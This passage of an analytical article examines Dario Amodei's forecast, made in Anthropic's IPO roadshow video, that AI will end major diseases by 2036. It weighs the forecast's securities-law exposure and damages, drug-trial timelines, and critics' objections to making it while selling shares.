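That limit helped a drug company in *Tongue v. Sanofi*, which the federal appeals court in New York decided in 2016. Sanofi and its subsidiary Genzyme had expressed optimism that US regulators would approve a multiple sclerosis drug, without disclosing that the regulators had repeatedly questioned the design of its trials. The regulators at first refused to approve it. Investors sued and lost, partly because they were sophisticated and could expect a company and its regulator to argue about evidence.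 Since Sanofi did not have to disclose its own regulator's doubts about a particular drug, Amodei could probably leave out other scientists' doubts about a prediction for 2036.

### The best case for a buyer, and Anthropic's reply

A buyer's strongest argument would rest on Amodei's own views rather than those of other scientists. He told investors that these diseases "will be relics of the past", and they could fairly assume that his reasons supported so strong a claim. The buyer's lawyer could argue that Amodei's 2024 essay made a conditional forecast and aimed only for better treatment of heart disease, but that in the video he dropped the condition and presented every goal as if it were the most ambitious one.

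The lawyer could add that Amodei, according to Nolan, puts the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Someone who believes that can be at most 75% to 90% confident that AI will end cancer without destroying humanity, even before allowing for any medical difficulty. Yet Amodei said "will be" and gave no probability. The lawyer could also point to his more cautious remarks on listing day, after the buyers had committed their money.

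Anthropic would reply that viewers should take the sentence in context. In the video, Amodei talked about getting the risks right immediately after he mentioned the diseases. The founders' letter, above the video on the same web page, begins its passage on cures with "If managed well" and uses "could". The essay had been public for two years. Anyone buying shares in an AI company would also realise that AI has to improve a great deal before it can end heart disease.

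Anthropic could not use the listing-day remarks in its defence, because under Rule 159 courts must ignore information that buyers received only after committing to buy. The buyer could still use those remarks as evidence of what Amodei believed in November.

I think Anthropic's reply is good enough on timing but weaker on the diseases. A viewer could guess that the forecast depended on better AI, but could hardly guess that "relics of the past" meant improved treatment of heart disease. The buyer would still have to persuade a court that this difference mattered to someone choosing shares in a software company, and would probably fail to do so.

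### Theranos and Facebook

Critics of the prediction have compared Amodei to Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of the blood-testing company Theranos. A jury convicted her in January 2022 of defrauding investors, and the judge sentenced her to more than 11 years in prison. The two are similar in that both raised money while talking about transforming medicine.

But Holmes lied about the past and present. Investors heard that the US military was using Theranos devices in the field, which it was not. They received reports carrying the logos of large drug companies that had not endorsed the technology, and Holmes admitted at trial that she had added the logos. Theranos was also running many of its tests on other manufacturers' machines. Witnesses and documents could prove at the time that Holmes's claims were false, but no witness could have testified in November 2026 that cancer would still be common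 in 2036.

Prosecutors accused Holmes of telling investors to expect about $1 billion in revenue in 2015 when she knew that Theranos would earn very little. So a forecast can be part of a fraud if the speaker has private information that contradicts it. A similar case against Amodei would require evidence that, for example, he had read an internal Anthropic study concluding that its models could not speed up cancer research much.

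Facebook's IPO is a closer comparison, because the dispute was about what a company knew during its roadshow. Facebook sold shares at $38 in May 2012. Its users were moving to mobile phones, where it showed few advertisements. During the roadshow, it lowered its revenue forecasts and told the underwriters' analysts, who cut their own estimates. Some large investors heard about the analysts' cuts. Small investors had a prospectus that warned the shift to phones might hurt revenue. They sued after the shares fell, arguing that the shift had already hurt revenue.

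In 2013 a federal judge in New York let the case against Facebook continue, because a warning that something may happen can mislead people if it has already happened. Facebook denied wrongdoing and settled in 2018 for $35 million, about 0.2% of the $16 billion IPO. The case was about a present fact that Facebook had told only some people. Amodei gave everyone the same prediction at once, and his earlier, more careful version was free to read online.

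### How the sentence could have been riskier

Small changes in wording would have given a buyer a better case. Suppose Amodei had said, "Our scientists agree that these will be relics of the past in less than a decade." That version makes a factual claim about the scientists. A lawyer could question them under oath, and the claim would be false if half of them rejected the prediction.

"We are on track to end Alzheimer's by 2036" would be even riskier. To be on track, a company must have a plan and have made some of the planned progress. Anthropic's announced programmes are for other diseases, so its lawyers would have had trouble showing either.

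A speaker can also mislead investors by leaving out too much of a true result. If Amodei had described the tenfold rise in cell activity from the Claude Code work as making a cancer therapy ten times as effective, many investors would have imagined patients recovering.

The clearest fraud would be an invented result, such as "A drug that Claude designed has reversed Alzheimer's in patients, and in less than a decade the disease will be a relic of the past." Anthropic has announced no such drug. If Amodei knew there was none, the statement could support claims under Section 12(a)(2), Rule 10b-5 and Section 17(a), and possibly a criminal prosecution. Adding "I think" would not help, because he would know whether the drug existed. Warnings would not help either, because the "bespeaks caution" doctrine protects forecasts, not false statements about the present.

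### What a buyer could recover

Suppose an investor bought one share in the IPO at $83 and later sold it for $60. Under Section 12(a)(2), the investor would claim the $23 difference, plus interest and minus any dividends. An investor who still held the share could instead return it and seek the $83.

Anthropic could then reduce the claim by proving that other things caused the fall. If it proved that a general drop in technology shares explained $14 and a disappointing sales report another $7, the buyer would be left with $2. If it proved that other causes explained the whole $23, the buyer would get nothing. This would be a strong defence to a claim about the disease forecast, because Anthropic's share price is much more likely to fall over revenue or the cost of computing than over news about Alzheimer's disease. Under Rule 10b-5, the buyer would instead have to prove that the price fell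 because the truth about the forecast came out.

The opening price complicates the legal question for people who did not get shares in the IPO. DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026) reported that the stock opened at $111.50 and closed its first day at $97.17.

| Buyer | Paid | Sold at | Gain or loss | Most they could claim under Section 12(a)(2), before interest |
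|---|---|---|---|---|
| in the IPO | $83 | $60 (hypothetical) | loss of $23 | $23 |
| in the IPO | $83 | $97.17 | gain of $14.17 | nothing |
| on Nasdaq, at the opening | $111.50 | $60 (hypothetical) | loss of $51.50 | nothing |

The Nasdaq buyer lost the most but has no claim under Section 12(a)(2), which courts generally limit to people who bought in the offering. That buyer would have to sue under Rule 10b-5. If the registration statement itself were false, the buyer could also sue under Section 11, but damages there are calculated as if the buyer had paid no more than the offering price, so the $51.50 loss would produce a claim of only $23.

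A buyer who paid $83 has no loss to recover while the shares trade above that price, and would lose money by returning a share worth $97.17 for $83. Fortune reported in December that the shares had dipped below $83 within a week of listing but were about 45% above it by the 4th. Someone who sold during the dip could claim only the small amount they lost.

Anthropic sold 980 million shares, so a loss of $23 on each would total about $22.5 billion. No court is likely to award anything close to that over one sentence about diseases, but the potential total helps explain why companies are careful in IPOs.

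### Where and when a buyer could sue

In September 2025 the SEC announced that it would no longer delay a company's IPO for requiring shareholders to take securities claims to private arbitration instead of court. Under such a clause, each shareholder would normally have to bring a separate case, and few people would hire a lawyer to recover $2,300, the full claim on 100 shares in the example.

Bloomberg Law's *SEC War on ‘Frivolous’ Litigation Upends Wall Street Cop’s Role* (2026) reports that companies have been slow to accept the offer. Laura Posner, a lawyer who represents shareholders, told Bloomberg Law that company advisers were recommending against it. She argued that large investors would bring their own arbitrations and refuse to settle for "10, 15, 20 cents on the dollar". Posner has an interest in keeping these cases in court, but her point seems right for Anthropic, whose IPO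 attracted many large investors. A company facing hundreds of separate arbitrations might well prefer a class action.

Anthropic probably could not force stockholders to arbitrate securities claims, because it is a Delaware corporation. Delaware changed its law in 2025 so that a company restricting where stockholders can bring such claims must let them use at least one court in the state. Lawyers generally read this as ruling out compulsory arbitration.

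Delaware lets a company choose which courts hear shareholders' claims. Since a 2020 decision by the state's Supreme Court, many new Delaware companies have required claims under the 1933 Act to go to federal court and disputes about internal management to go to Delaware's business court. A clause like that would affect where a buyer of Anthropic stock could sue over the video, but would not stop the buyer from suing or joining a class action. Any such clause should be described in the "Description of Capital Stock" section of Anthropic's prospectus.

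The time limits would be a bigger problem. A buyer must sue under Section 12(a)(2) within one year of when they discovered the misleading statement, or should have discovered it, and within three years of the sale. IPO buyers would therefore have until November 2029 at the latest. Private claims under Rule 10b-5 expire after five years at most, in November 2031.

Amodei's deadline for curing the diseases is November 2036, which is too late for buyers to wait and see whether he was right before suing. They would have to sue over what he knew or left out in 2026. The SEC has up to ten years to recover profits from deliberate fraud, so it could in theory wait until almost the end of the forecast period. By then it would know how many people still had cancer, but it would still have to prove what Amodei believed when he made the video.

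## Whether the forecast fits the time medicines take

At the average pace of recent years, a drug that entered its first human trial on the day of the video would reach the market in May 2037, six months after Amodei's deadline. Some drugs take much less time than average, and the prediction would be much easier to fulfill under some readings of "relics of the past" than under others.

### What would count as a relic

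On the strictest reading, curing a disease means that nobody develops it any more. On a weaker reading, doctors can cure most people who have it. On the weakest, treatment controls the illness and patients live long lives, as most people with HIV can if they get the drugs.

| Disease | No new cases | Most patients cured | Illness under control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | doctors stop tumours that are already growing in 2026 | patients survive about as long as people who never had cancer | advanced cancer rarely kills |
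| Alzheimer's | a preventive drug works in people who still feel well | patients recover lost memory | decline stops soon after diagnosis |
| Heart disease | arteries stay clear, or treatment clears them | damaged hearts recover | people on treatment rarely have heart attacks |
| Mental illness | doctors prevent the first episode | patients stay well after treatment ends | patients stay well during treatment |

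A cancer cure takes years to confirm. The Argument, an American magazine, suggested that "cure" could mean a five-year survival rate no different from that of people without cancer. Doctors would need to have the drugs and treat patients with them by November 2031 to measure five-year survival by the November 2036 deadline.

Amyloid, a protein linked to Alzheimer's disease, builds up in the brain for 15 to 20 years before symptoms appear. Many of the people who will first notice symptoms in 2036 therefore already have this build-up, and a drug that worked only before it began would come too late for them.

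Heart disease is the easiest of the four on the weakest reading of the forecast, because cheap drugs for blood pressure and cholesterol already prevent many heart attacks. Getting more people to take them would do a lot of good without any new discovery. On any reading, the forecast is hardest to test for mental illness, because depression and schizophrenia have no blood test and a patient who seems cured may relapse years later.

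In a post that Marcus reproduced, Nicolas Kirchuk, the cancer-medicine executive who doubted the deadline, thought the weakest reading was realistic for advanced cancer. He expected it to become a chronic disease "like HIV". That would be a wonderful result, but few people would call a chronic disease like HIV a relic of the past.

### Counting back from November 2036

A new drug first goes through laboratory and animal tests. Phase 1 trials then check its safety in a small group of people, Phase 2 trials give the first real evidence of whether it works, and Phase 3 trials compare it with a placebo or the usual treatment in a larger group. After that, a regulator reviews the results.

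In 2021, the trade group BIO and two data firms, Informa Pharma Intelligence and QLS Advisors, published widely used averages for these stages, based on trials from 2011 to 2020. Those averages don't cover laboratory work, so for that the table uses a 2010 estimate by Steven Paul and colleagues at Eli Lilly. The last column assumes that a drug takes two years after approval to reach most patients.

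| Stage | Average length | Share of drugs that pass | Latest start for approval by November 2036 | Latest start with two years for uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal work | 5.5 years | not comparable | November 2020 | November 2018 |
| Phase 1 | 2.3 years | 52% | May 2026 | May 2024 |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 years | 29% | August 2028 | August 2026 |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 years | 58% | April 2032 | April 2030 |
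| Review | 1.3 years | 91% | July 2035 | July 2033 |

At these speeds, any drug that will end a disease by the deadline was already in human trials six months before Amodei spoke, and scientists began work on it around 2020. The "powerful AI" in his 2024 essay therefore could not have discovered it. AI can produce the cures only if it greatly shortens the time drug development takes.

Other estimates are similar. Shrivastav gave 10 to 12 years for the whole process. Marcus quoted an anonymous poster who had looked at the 20 most recently approved drugs and found a median of 10 years and a mean of 14 from first human test to US approval.

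Allowing two years for uptake is generous to Amodei. In December 2013, US regulators approved sofosbuvir, a pill that, combined with other drugs, cures more than nine in ten people with hepatitis C, usually within about three months. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later looked at Americans whose infection a laboratory had confirmed between 2013 and 2022, and found evidence that only about a third were free of the virus. Price and insurers' restrictions were among the reasons.

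Most drugs that enter trials also fail. Multiplying the four pass rates in the table gives 7.9%, so about 13 drugs enter Phase 1 for each one approved. The overall rate is lower in all four of Amodei's fields: 7.3% in psychiatry, 5.9% in neurology, 5.3% in cancer and 4.8% in heart and circulatory disease. An approved drug isn't necessarily a cure, and many approved cancer drugs give patients a few extra months.

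### What is in trials already

Jeffrey Cummings and colleagues counted 138 Alzheimer's drugs in 182 trials at the start of 2025. Cummings had earlier found that regulators approved only one of the 244 Alzheimer's drugs that companies tested between 2002 and 2012.

Lecanemab, which removes amyloid, later slowed patients' decline by 27% over 18 months in a trial of 1,795 people, and it won full US approval in 2023. But it did not stop the decline, and testing whether it can prevent symptoms takes longer. The prevention trial, AHEAD 3-45, began in 2020 and treats each volunteer for four years.

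Heart trials can be even slower, because researchers have to wait for heart attacks to happen. In December 2019, Novartis began a trial of pelacarsen, which lowers an inherited kind of cholesterol particle. The trial enrolled more than 8,000 people, and six years after it began, Novartis was still waiting for the result.

Trials of drugs for mental illness are quick. The main trials of the schizophrenia drug Cobenfy, which won US approval in September 2024, lasted only five weeks. But Eli Lilly had tested one of Cobenfy's two ingredients in the 1990s and abandoned it because of side effects. The delay came from finding a way to make the drug tolerable, a kind of problem that a very capable AI might solve sooner.

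Cancer has far more drugs in trials than the other three, so it will probably produce the most approvals by 2036. But cancer is hundreds of different diseases, and each new drug usually helps with only a few of them.

### An AI-found drug on the same calendar

Rentosertib, from the biotech company Insilico Medicine, is the best available example of how much time AI has saved so far. It is intended to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and is usually fatal within a few years of diagnosis. Insilico used AI to choose the protein the drug acts on and to design the molecule. On 9 September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first patient in what it called the world's first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI.

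Insilico began the project in 2019 and gave the drug to a human volunteer in late 2021. Laboratory work alone takes more than five years by the table's estimate, so AI may have saved about three. Development then continued at a more ordinary speed. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on placebo lost 20.

The new trial is to enrol 320 people at 47 centres in China and last 52 weeks, according to 金融界's *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026). Its main measure is how quickly the amount of air a patient can forcefully breathe out declines over the year. A trial that measures a year of decline has to last a year, however intelligent the AI, unless researchers find a different measure that regulators will trust.

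The trial's lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well, which would put it between September 2029 and September 2030. Development would then have taken 10 or 11 years in total. If work on a drug for one of Amodei's four diseases began today and kept to the same schedule, the drug would arrive in 2036 or 2037, close enough to the deadline that meeting it would be a matter of luck. Even if rentosertib succeeds, it would slow patients' decline or perhaps bring a small recovery, but it would not cure the disease.

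One drug is weak evidence about AI drugs in general. In 2024, Madura Jayatunga and colleagues examined the trial records of drugs that AI had helped to discover, and found that 80% to 90% passed Phase 1, well above the usual rate. About 40% passed Phase 2, but only ten drugs had got that far. If those rates held and success rates in the later stages stayed the same, about 18% of AI drugs would reach the market instead of 8%, but the trials would take just as long.

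AI models have improved greatly since Insilico designed rentosertib, so the next drugs may spend much less time in the laboratory. In November 2026, Anthropic's drug candidates were too recent to show whether this is happening, and most have not reached human testing.

### The medical objections

Dave Ricks, who runs Eli Lilly, gave two reasons for doubting the deadline. "The map of biology is still largely a blank page," he wrote, and "randomized human proof is the long pole in the tent", meaning the part that takes longest. Even if AI quickly worked out the missing biology, companies would still have to give the drug to some patients, withhold it from others, and wait for the results.

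Ricks is well placed to judge. IT之家's *礼来CEO回应“AI十年内攻克癌症* (2026) reports that his company, Lilly, sells medicines in about 90 countries and works on heart disease, cancer and brain disorders. He also has a financial interest, because Lilly earns much of its money from drugs that people take for years, and curing chronic disease would reduce the need for them. But a drug company would also gain enormously from finding the cures first, so he has little apparent reason to talk them down.

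The cardiologist Eric Topol called the goal impossible in a post but gave no reasons. He founded a research institute at Scripps Research in California and has written a book in favour of AI in medicine. Karl Lauterbach, the former German health minister, is a physician and epidemiologist. By Constantin's account, his objection covered cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness but did not mention heart disease. Constantin also noted that Truman Dickerson had collected objections from doctors and a biotech executive for Business Insider. TechSpot similarly reported that some experts thought AI could be important against cancer and Alzheimer's but saw no chance of a complete cure in ten years because trials take so long.

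Drug developer Rod Wong, a doctor and self-described "AI bull" who expects timelines to get a lot shorter, listed steps that companies must complete, including mouse experiments, manufacturing and meetings with the regulator. Rich Law, another drug developer, thought scientists had data on less than 1% of biology, and that a drug needs five to eight years in the clinic. The clinic estimate is less damaging to Amodei's forecast than Law seemed to think, because if trials take five years, AI has until late 2031 to find the drug.

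Topol, Ricks, Wong, Law and Kirchuk all expect AI to improve medicine, and they disagree with Amodei mostly about the timing. They differ widely on how much it will improve. Law predicted "a few better drugs slightly faster", while Kirchuk hoped to make advanced cancer survivable.

Jeff Leiden, the executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, was more doubtful about the technology. He told the Wall Street Journal, as Ramesh reported, that Vertex had tried about 50 AI companies on a database of 10,000 compounds and none had independently produced a working drug. He was responding to a different claim, that AI could cure 90% of human diseases within seven years. His experience counts against AI companies that promised drugs in the past, but it is weak evidence about models that did not exist when Vertex ran its tests.

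### Why Amodei expects faster trials

In the 2024 essay, Amodei anticipated the objection about trials. He argued that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and that a drug that plainly works is much easier to test. If a cancer drug adds two months of life and has serious side effects, researchers need a huge trial to tell whether it does more good than harm, and regulators then face a difficult decision.

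The statistics support him, because a trial of a stronger drug needs fewer patients. In a trial that compares a drug with a placebo, the strength of the effect can be measured by *d*, the difference between the two groups' average results divided by the normal spread of results among patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual threshold for statistical significance, each group needs about 15.7/*d*² patients. That is about 390 per group for a weak drug with a *d* of 0.2, and 44 for a drug three times as strong.

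Imatinib, a drug for chronic myeloid leukaemia, entered its first human trial in June 1998. Nearly every patient on an adequate dose responded, and US regulators approved it in May 2001, less than three years later. Amodei's own example of fast development was the Covid vaccines, which he wrote had taken nine months. He thought they should have taken about two months, and that developing a drug in roughly a year, from start to finish, would be fast enough for his forecast.

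The forecast's timing is possible if new drugs get through trials and review as quickly as imatinib did. Suppose powerful AI arrives in January 2028 and finds a drug within a year. Three years of trials and review would bring it to market in January 2032, leaving almost five years for patients to get it before the forecast's deadline. At the average pace, it would reach the market in the middle of 2039.

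But imatinib worked so well because a single faulty gene drives that leukaemia, and scientists had known about the fault for years. Most cancers have many genetic faults, which differ between patients and change during treatment. The Covid trials were quick partly because the virus was everywhere, so researchers soon had enough infections to count. Alzheimer's patients decline over years, so even a smaller trial has to follow each of them long enough to see a difference.

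Small trials also miss dangers. If 44 people take a drug that kills one user in 50, there is a 41% chance that none of them dies from it. Someone with advanced cancer might accept that uncertainty, but a healthy 60-year-old taking a pill to prevent Alzheimer's should not, and neither should a regulator. The stronger-drugs argument is therefore more convincing for people already very ill than for prevention, which was Amodei's goal for Alzheimer's.

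Better measurement could shorten trials. Amodei thought that scientists had failed to understand Alzheimer's partly because they could not isolate the effects of different biological changes, and that AI could invent tools to do so. If a blood test taken three months into a trial reliably predicted a patient's memory five years later, researchers could finish the trial in months instead of years. Regulators already do something similar in heart medicine, where they accept a fall in LDL cholesterol as grounds for approving certain drugs.

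Such shortcuts can badly mislead researchers. Pfizer's torcetrapib looked excellent by one such measure, raising HDL, the "good" cholesterol, by about 70%. But in a trial of about 15,000 people, more of those taking it died than of those not taking it, and Pfizer stopped development in December 2006. Proving that a new blood test predicts memory five years later requires at least one five-year wait, unless researchers can test it on old blood samples from people whose outcomes are already known.

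Amodei also relied on parallel work. If ten possible treatments each have a 20% chance of working, researchers who test them one after another may run out of time. If they test all ten at once, the chance that at least one works is 89%, assuming the results are independent. Amodei expected AI to manage many such programmes together, and to need fewer attempts because better cell and animal models, or even simulations, would rule out failures before they reached patients.

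All of those programmes need volunteers, but fewer than one in ten American adults with cancer join a treatment trial. More effective drugs would reduce the number of volunteers each trial needs and might attract more people, but hospitals would still have to run far more trials than they do now. AI can do much of the paperwork and find suitable patients, but people still have to give the infusions and do the scans.

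Together, the essay's arguments make a few spectacular successes by 2036 quite plausible. They fall far short of showing that cures for all four groups of diseases are plausible by then, because those cures would require drugs as good as imatinib for hundreds of conditions, many of which scientists do not yet understand.

### What success in mathematics adds

Predictions that AI would progress slowly have a poor recent record. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about the future of AI, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, in which the median answer was that AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, a million-dollar prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations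 for fluid flow, though formal validation could take several years. He also reports that by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

Todd found that the general public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) had underestimated AI the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd noted that in July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted the mathematical breakthroughs, and that Marcus had dismissed his prediction as "pure fantasy". Sixteen months later, Marcus used almost the same phrase about Amodei's prediction on mental illness.

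Other forecasters did better than Todd's account suggests. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for the top score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Forecasts for a test of hacking skills were 20 percentage points too low. So people have sometimes predicted the next year of AI progress quite well, but then failed to predict the progress that followed.

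In mathematics, a computer can check a formal proof in hours or days, and an AI can try a thousand approaches without needing approval. A proposed cure for Alzheimer's disease has to be tested in people, because it may look elegant and do nothing in a human brain. Researchers also lack many of the facts needed to cure Alzheimer's and can get them only by experiment, whereas the facts needed to prove a theorem follow from axioms mathematicians already have.

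The mathematical results are evidence about when powerful AI will arrive. Amodei's definition of it included proving unsolved theorems, and AI met that part much sooner than most researchers expected. People who rejected the 2036 date because they thought such AI was decades away now have good reason to take it more seriously, but those who rejected it because prevention trials last for years have much less reason to change their minds.

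Todd's own results point to the same difference between what AI can do and its effects on the world. Forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on tests, but most correctly expected that it would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment.

Todd also suggested that when company leaders predict something within six months, people should expect it in six to 18 months. Stretching Amodei's ten years by the same proportion gives a date between 2036 and 2056. Todd's rule comes from short forecasts about software, so it may well be too optimistic for a forecast about human bodies. Even so, a drug that scientists began work on in November 2026 would, at the average pace, reach the market in late 2042, well within that range.

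## The dispute over predicting cures while selling shares

Most critics of Amodei's prediction that AI will end most cancer by 2036 attacked the date, but some objected to his making it in a video selling shares, an objection that even someone who believed the prediction could share. These critics complained that Amodei would gain if investors believed him, that nobody could check the forecast before buying shares, or that broken promises would make people distrust AI companies.

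### What Amodei stood to gain

TechSpot reported that biotech executive Rami Elghandour said using such comments in an IPO pitch reeks "of desperation". TechSpot's own reporter asked sarcastically who wouldn't want to invest in a company promising to cure cancer. Marcus wrote that Amodei's medical promises "would have made Elizabeth Holmes blush" and gave everyone a reason to run away.

Under the terms of 10 November, each founder was to sell about 3.4 million shares, so every extra dollar on the share price would bring Amodei about $3.4 million and Anthropic about $801 million. But the company was hardly desperate for money, with $131 billion on hand and revenue growing fast. Elghandour may have meant the tone, which is a matter of taste.

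The more serious complaint is that a seller's praise is weak evidence, because he has a reason to offer it whether or not he believes it. The best reply is that Amodei published the forecast two years earlier, so nobody has to rely on the video to know what he thinks. He also had a personal reason to care about medicine. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* (Lichtenberg, 2025) described him becoming emotional about his father's death more than a year before the IPO.

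That reply addresses the suspicion that he made up the forecast to sell shares. But the incentive to exaggerate affects sincere people too, and Amodei used firmer words in the video than in his essay.

In a post that Marcus reproduced, the philosopher Megan Fritts accused Amodei and his peers of running a "doomsday cult, healing miracles cult, secret knowledge cult, messianic cult" all at once, and she thought it had been effective. Someone who frightens people and then offers them a miracle does give them two reasons to follow him. In the video, Amodei moved from predicting the end of disease to describing the kind of company that society could trust.

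But a technology can be both dangerous and useful, and a company that believes this should tell investors both. Anthropic also gave investors 69,800 words about what could go wrong, and cult leaders don't usually give their followers such warnings. Many of the people most worried about AI don't follow Anthropic. Nolan (2026) reported in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that more than 100 protesters gathered outside the company's headquarters on listing day. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told her that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed".

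### Whether Anthropic needed to say it

A company with a mission has to tell investors what it is. Investors who dislike spending on unprofitable diseases should know about the mission before buying shares. The prospectus is a sensible place to describe it, and CBS News found the hope of cures stated there.

This is a good defence of stating an aim such as "We want AI to end cancer", from which investors could learn how the managers might spend their money. But "These will be relics of the past" is a claim about the world in 2036, and Amodei could have explained the mission without it.

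Saying nothing about cures could also mislead investors. If Anthropic's managers expect AI to end major diseases within a decade and plan accordingly, investors who hear only about software sales and human extinction will misunderstand what the managers are trying to do. But the founders had already described their medical hopes in their letter of 26 October, and Amodei could have repeated its cautious wording in the video instead of making the bold forecast or staying silent.

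### A forecast that nobody can check

The journalist Charlotte Alter asked how Amodei's claim meaningfully differed from Holmes saying that Theranos "can" test blood, if both meant only that it might one day be possible. The virologist Angela Rasmussen made the same comparison by jokingly announcing a test for every disease on earth from one drop of blood. Marcus reproduced both posts.

Amodei's forecast may be harder for investors to assess than Holmes's claims, because she lied about machines that already existed. A careful Theranos investor could have sent blood to both the company and a hospital and compared the results, but Anthropic's investors have no similar way to test the forecast.

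Most of them won't wait for the answer either. About 2.3 billion Anthropic shares changed hands in the first two weeks of trading, more than twice the number sold in the IPO, according to the Chinese report *Anthropic上演大反转* (新浪科技, 2026). Some shares traded more than once, but many early buyers had clearly sold already. Someone who buys because of the forecast can make money even if it is false, as long as the next buyer believes it too.

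Companies can offer investors targets nearer than ten years, even if, as Amodei's defenders could point out, every share purchase is a bet on the future. Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026) cites Reuters as reporting that Anthropic was aiming for up to $200 billion in annual revenue by 2028. Investors will know within about two years whether it is on track. A medical equivalent might be the number of drugs found with Claude that reach human trials by the end of 2028. Amodei could have given such a figure alongside the ten-year forecast so that investors could hold him to it.

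Singh thought that Amodei's listing-day speech about his father gave the public a way to judge what Anthropic does with its billions. The public would presumably look at how many years sooner treatments arrive, but Amodei set no target.

Patients can't check the forecast either, and they can't limit their risk by selling, as shareholders can. TechSpot repeated a remark by Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, that some AI researchers had taken up smoking because they were so confident that AI would cure cancer. Sankar may have been joking, and the researchers he described were already confident without the roadshow video. Still, a cure that arrives in 2036 won't help a smoker who has a heart attack in 2031. Patient groups seem to have stayed out of the dispute, although false hope could hurt their members more than it hurts shareholders.

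### The cost of a broken promise

The writer Alheli Picazo objected that the more fantastical the predictions chief executives make, "the stronger the case against trusting them or their product becomes". The Spanish medical publication Redacción Médica described prophecies about AI transforming medicine as recurrent and said this one sounded hollow to scientists.

Less than three months after conceding that AI companies had not delivered on their promises, Amodei made a very big prediction with a deadline.

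If Amodei is wrong, a biotech company in 2036 that made no such predictions might struggle to convince investors that its AI-designed drug is different. Something like this may already be happening. Ramesh reported that Jeff Leiden of Vertex called another forecast of rapid cures "complete BS" after his company's disappointing tests of AI firms. That experience would make it harder for a new firm with a better model to persuade him.

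However, one missed deadline did less damage than Picazo's argument implies. In 2003 Andrew von Eschenbach, then director of the US National Cancer Institute, set a goal of eliminating suffering and death from cancer by 2015. Almost 600,000 Americans died of cancer in 2015, and Congress increased the institute's budget the following year. The institute's other work was valuable enough to maintain its support despite one bad target, and Anthropic's might be too. But von Eschenbach was not selling shares, and investors who lose their savings may be less forgiving.

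If Reece is right that gloom causes distrust, a hopeful forecast might even increase trust. Neither he nor Picazo had evidence of how the public reacted to the video. Polling the same people on their trust in AI companies before and after they watched it could show whose view was more accurate.

### Brockman's forecast outside an IPO

In early November, Greg Brockman of OpenAI forecast significant strides in health within 12 to 18 months. According to TechSpot, he also said that AI could eventually make death a choice.

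Making death a choice would be a bigger achievement than ending four kinds of disease, but Brockman gave no date for it, so nobody can ever say he missed it. The part of his forecast with a deadline is vague enough that a few good drugs might satisfy it. Amodei took a greater risk of being wrong by naming both the diseases and the decade, and he deserves some credit for that.

Another difference is that Amodei's prediction was part of a formal share offer, with a price range published the same day, so an investor might act on it within a week. Nobody could respond to Brockman's remark by ordering shares in an OpenAI IPO.

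But OpenAI needs investors too. People were already arguing publicly about an OpenAI share sale in June, when *Marcus warns OpenAI IPO could sink AI supply chain* (Stan, 2026) reported Marcus's fear that OpenAI's problems would spread to suppliers such as Nvidia and Oracle. A hopeful forecast in November could help OpenAI raise money later. If the objection is to profiting from people's belief in a forecast, it also applies, less strongly, to Brockman's remark. The case against Amodei in particular has to rest on his firm deadline and Anthropic's immediate share sale.

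Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has also suggested that AI could cut drug development from about ten years to months or even weeks, according to Ramesh. Hassabis added that researchers would still have to show that a drug works without harmful side effects. Amodei did not include a similar caveat in the video, though it would have taken about ten seconds.

### The critics' own interests

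Marcus had rejected the IPO before he saw the video. In *Just say no to Anthropic's IPO* (Marcus, 2026), he objected to a valuation of up to $1.4 trillion for a company that had nearly $900 billion in future liabilities and had never made a profit, except possibly in one unusual quarter. He also noted that quarterly revenue growth had fallen from 147% to 47%. The disease forecast gave him another reason to object. His June warning about OpenAI shows that he was not singling out Anthropic, but he has built much of his reputation on doubting AI companies.

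Elghandour, Leiden and Dave Ricks of Eli Lilly have business interests in this dispute. An investor who is sure that AI will end cancer by 2036 should pay less for a company that hopes to be selling a cancer drug in 2040. But drug companies could also use AI to cut their own research costs, so they don't obviously gain by playing down what it can do. All three men also know more than most people about how medical promises fail.

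These interests matter when a critic asks readers to trust their expertise, but much less when the objection is that Amodei gains from a higher share price, because anyone can verify that from the offering terms.

The forecast had few prominent defenders. Reece liked the link between safety and benefits but didn't vouch for the deadline. Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* that three brokers, Canaccord, Oppenheimer and Wedbush, stayed positive about the shares after the fall. But brokers can favour the stock because of Anthropic's software business without expecting an end to Alzheimer's disease.

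Anthropic does not seem to have answered the criticism publicly. A spokesperson, responding to separate complaints about the company's safety culture, told Nolan that it was still putting safety and humans at the centre "while maximizing the benefits for humanity". It would have been better to explain whether Amodei still stood by the ten-year timeline and what he thought had to happen first.

### Whether the prediction sold shares

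Anthropic's shares sold very well after the video appeared, then fell sharply and recovered.

| Date in 2026 | Price per share | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 10 November | $70 to $78 | Anthropic publishes the video and the expected price range |
| 18 November | $83 | Anthropic sets the final price and enlarges the offering |
| 19 November | high of $115.10, close of $97.17 | first day of trading |
| 24 November | low of $75.61, close of $81.91 | first fall below the IPO price |
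| 25 November | low of $73.85 | lowest price so far |
| 3 December | close of $121.04 | record close |

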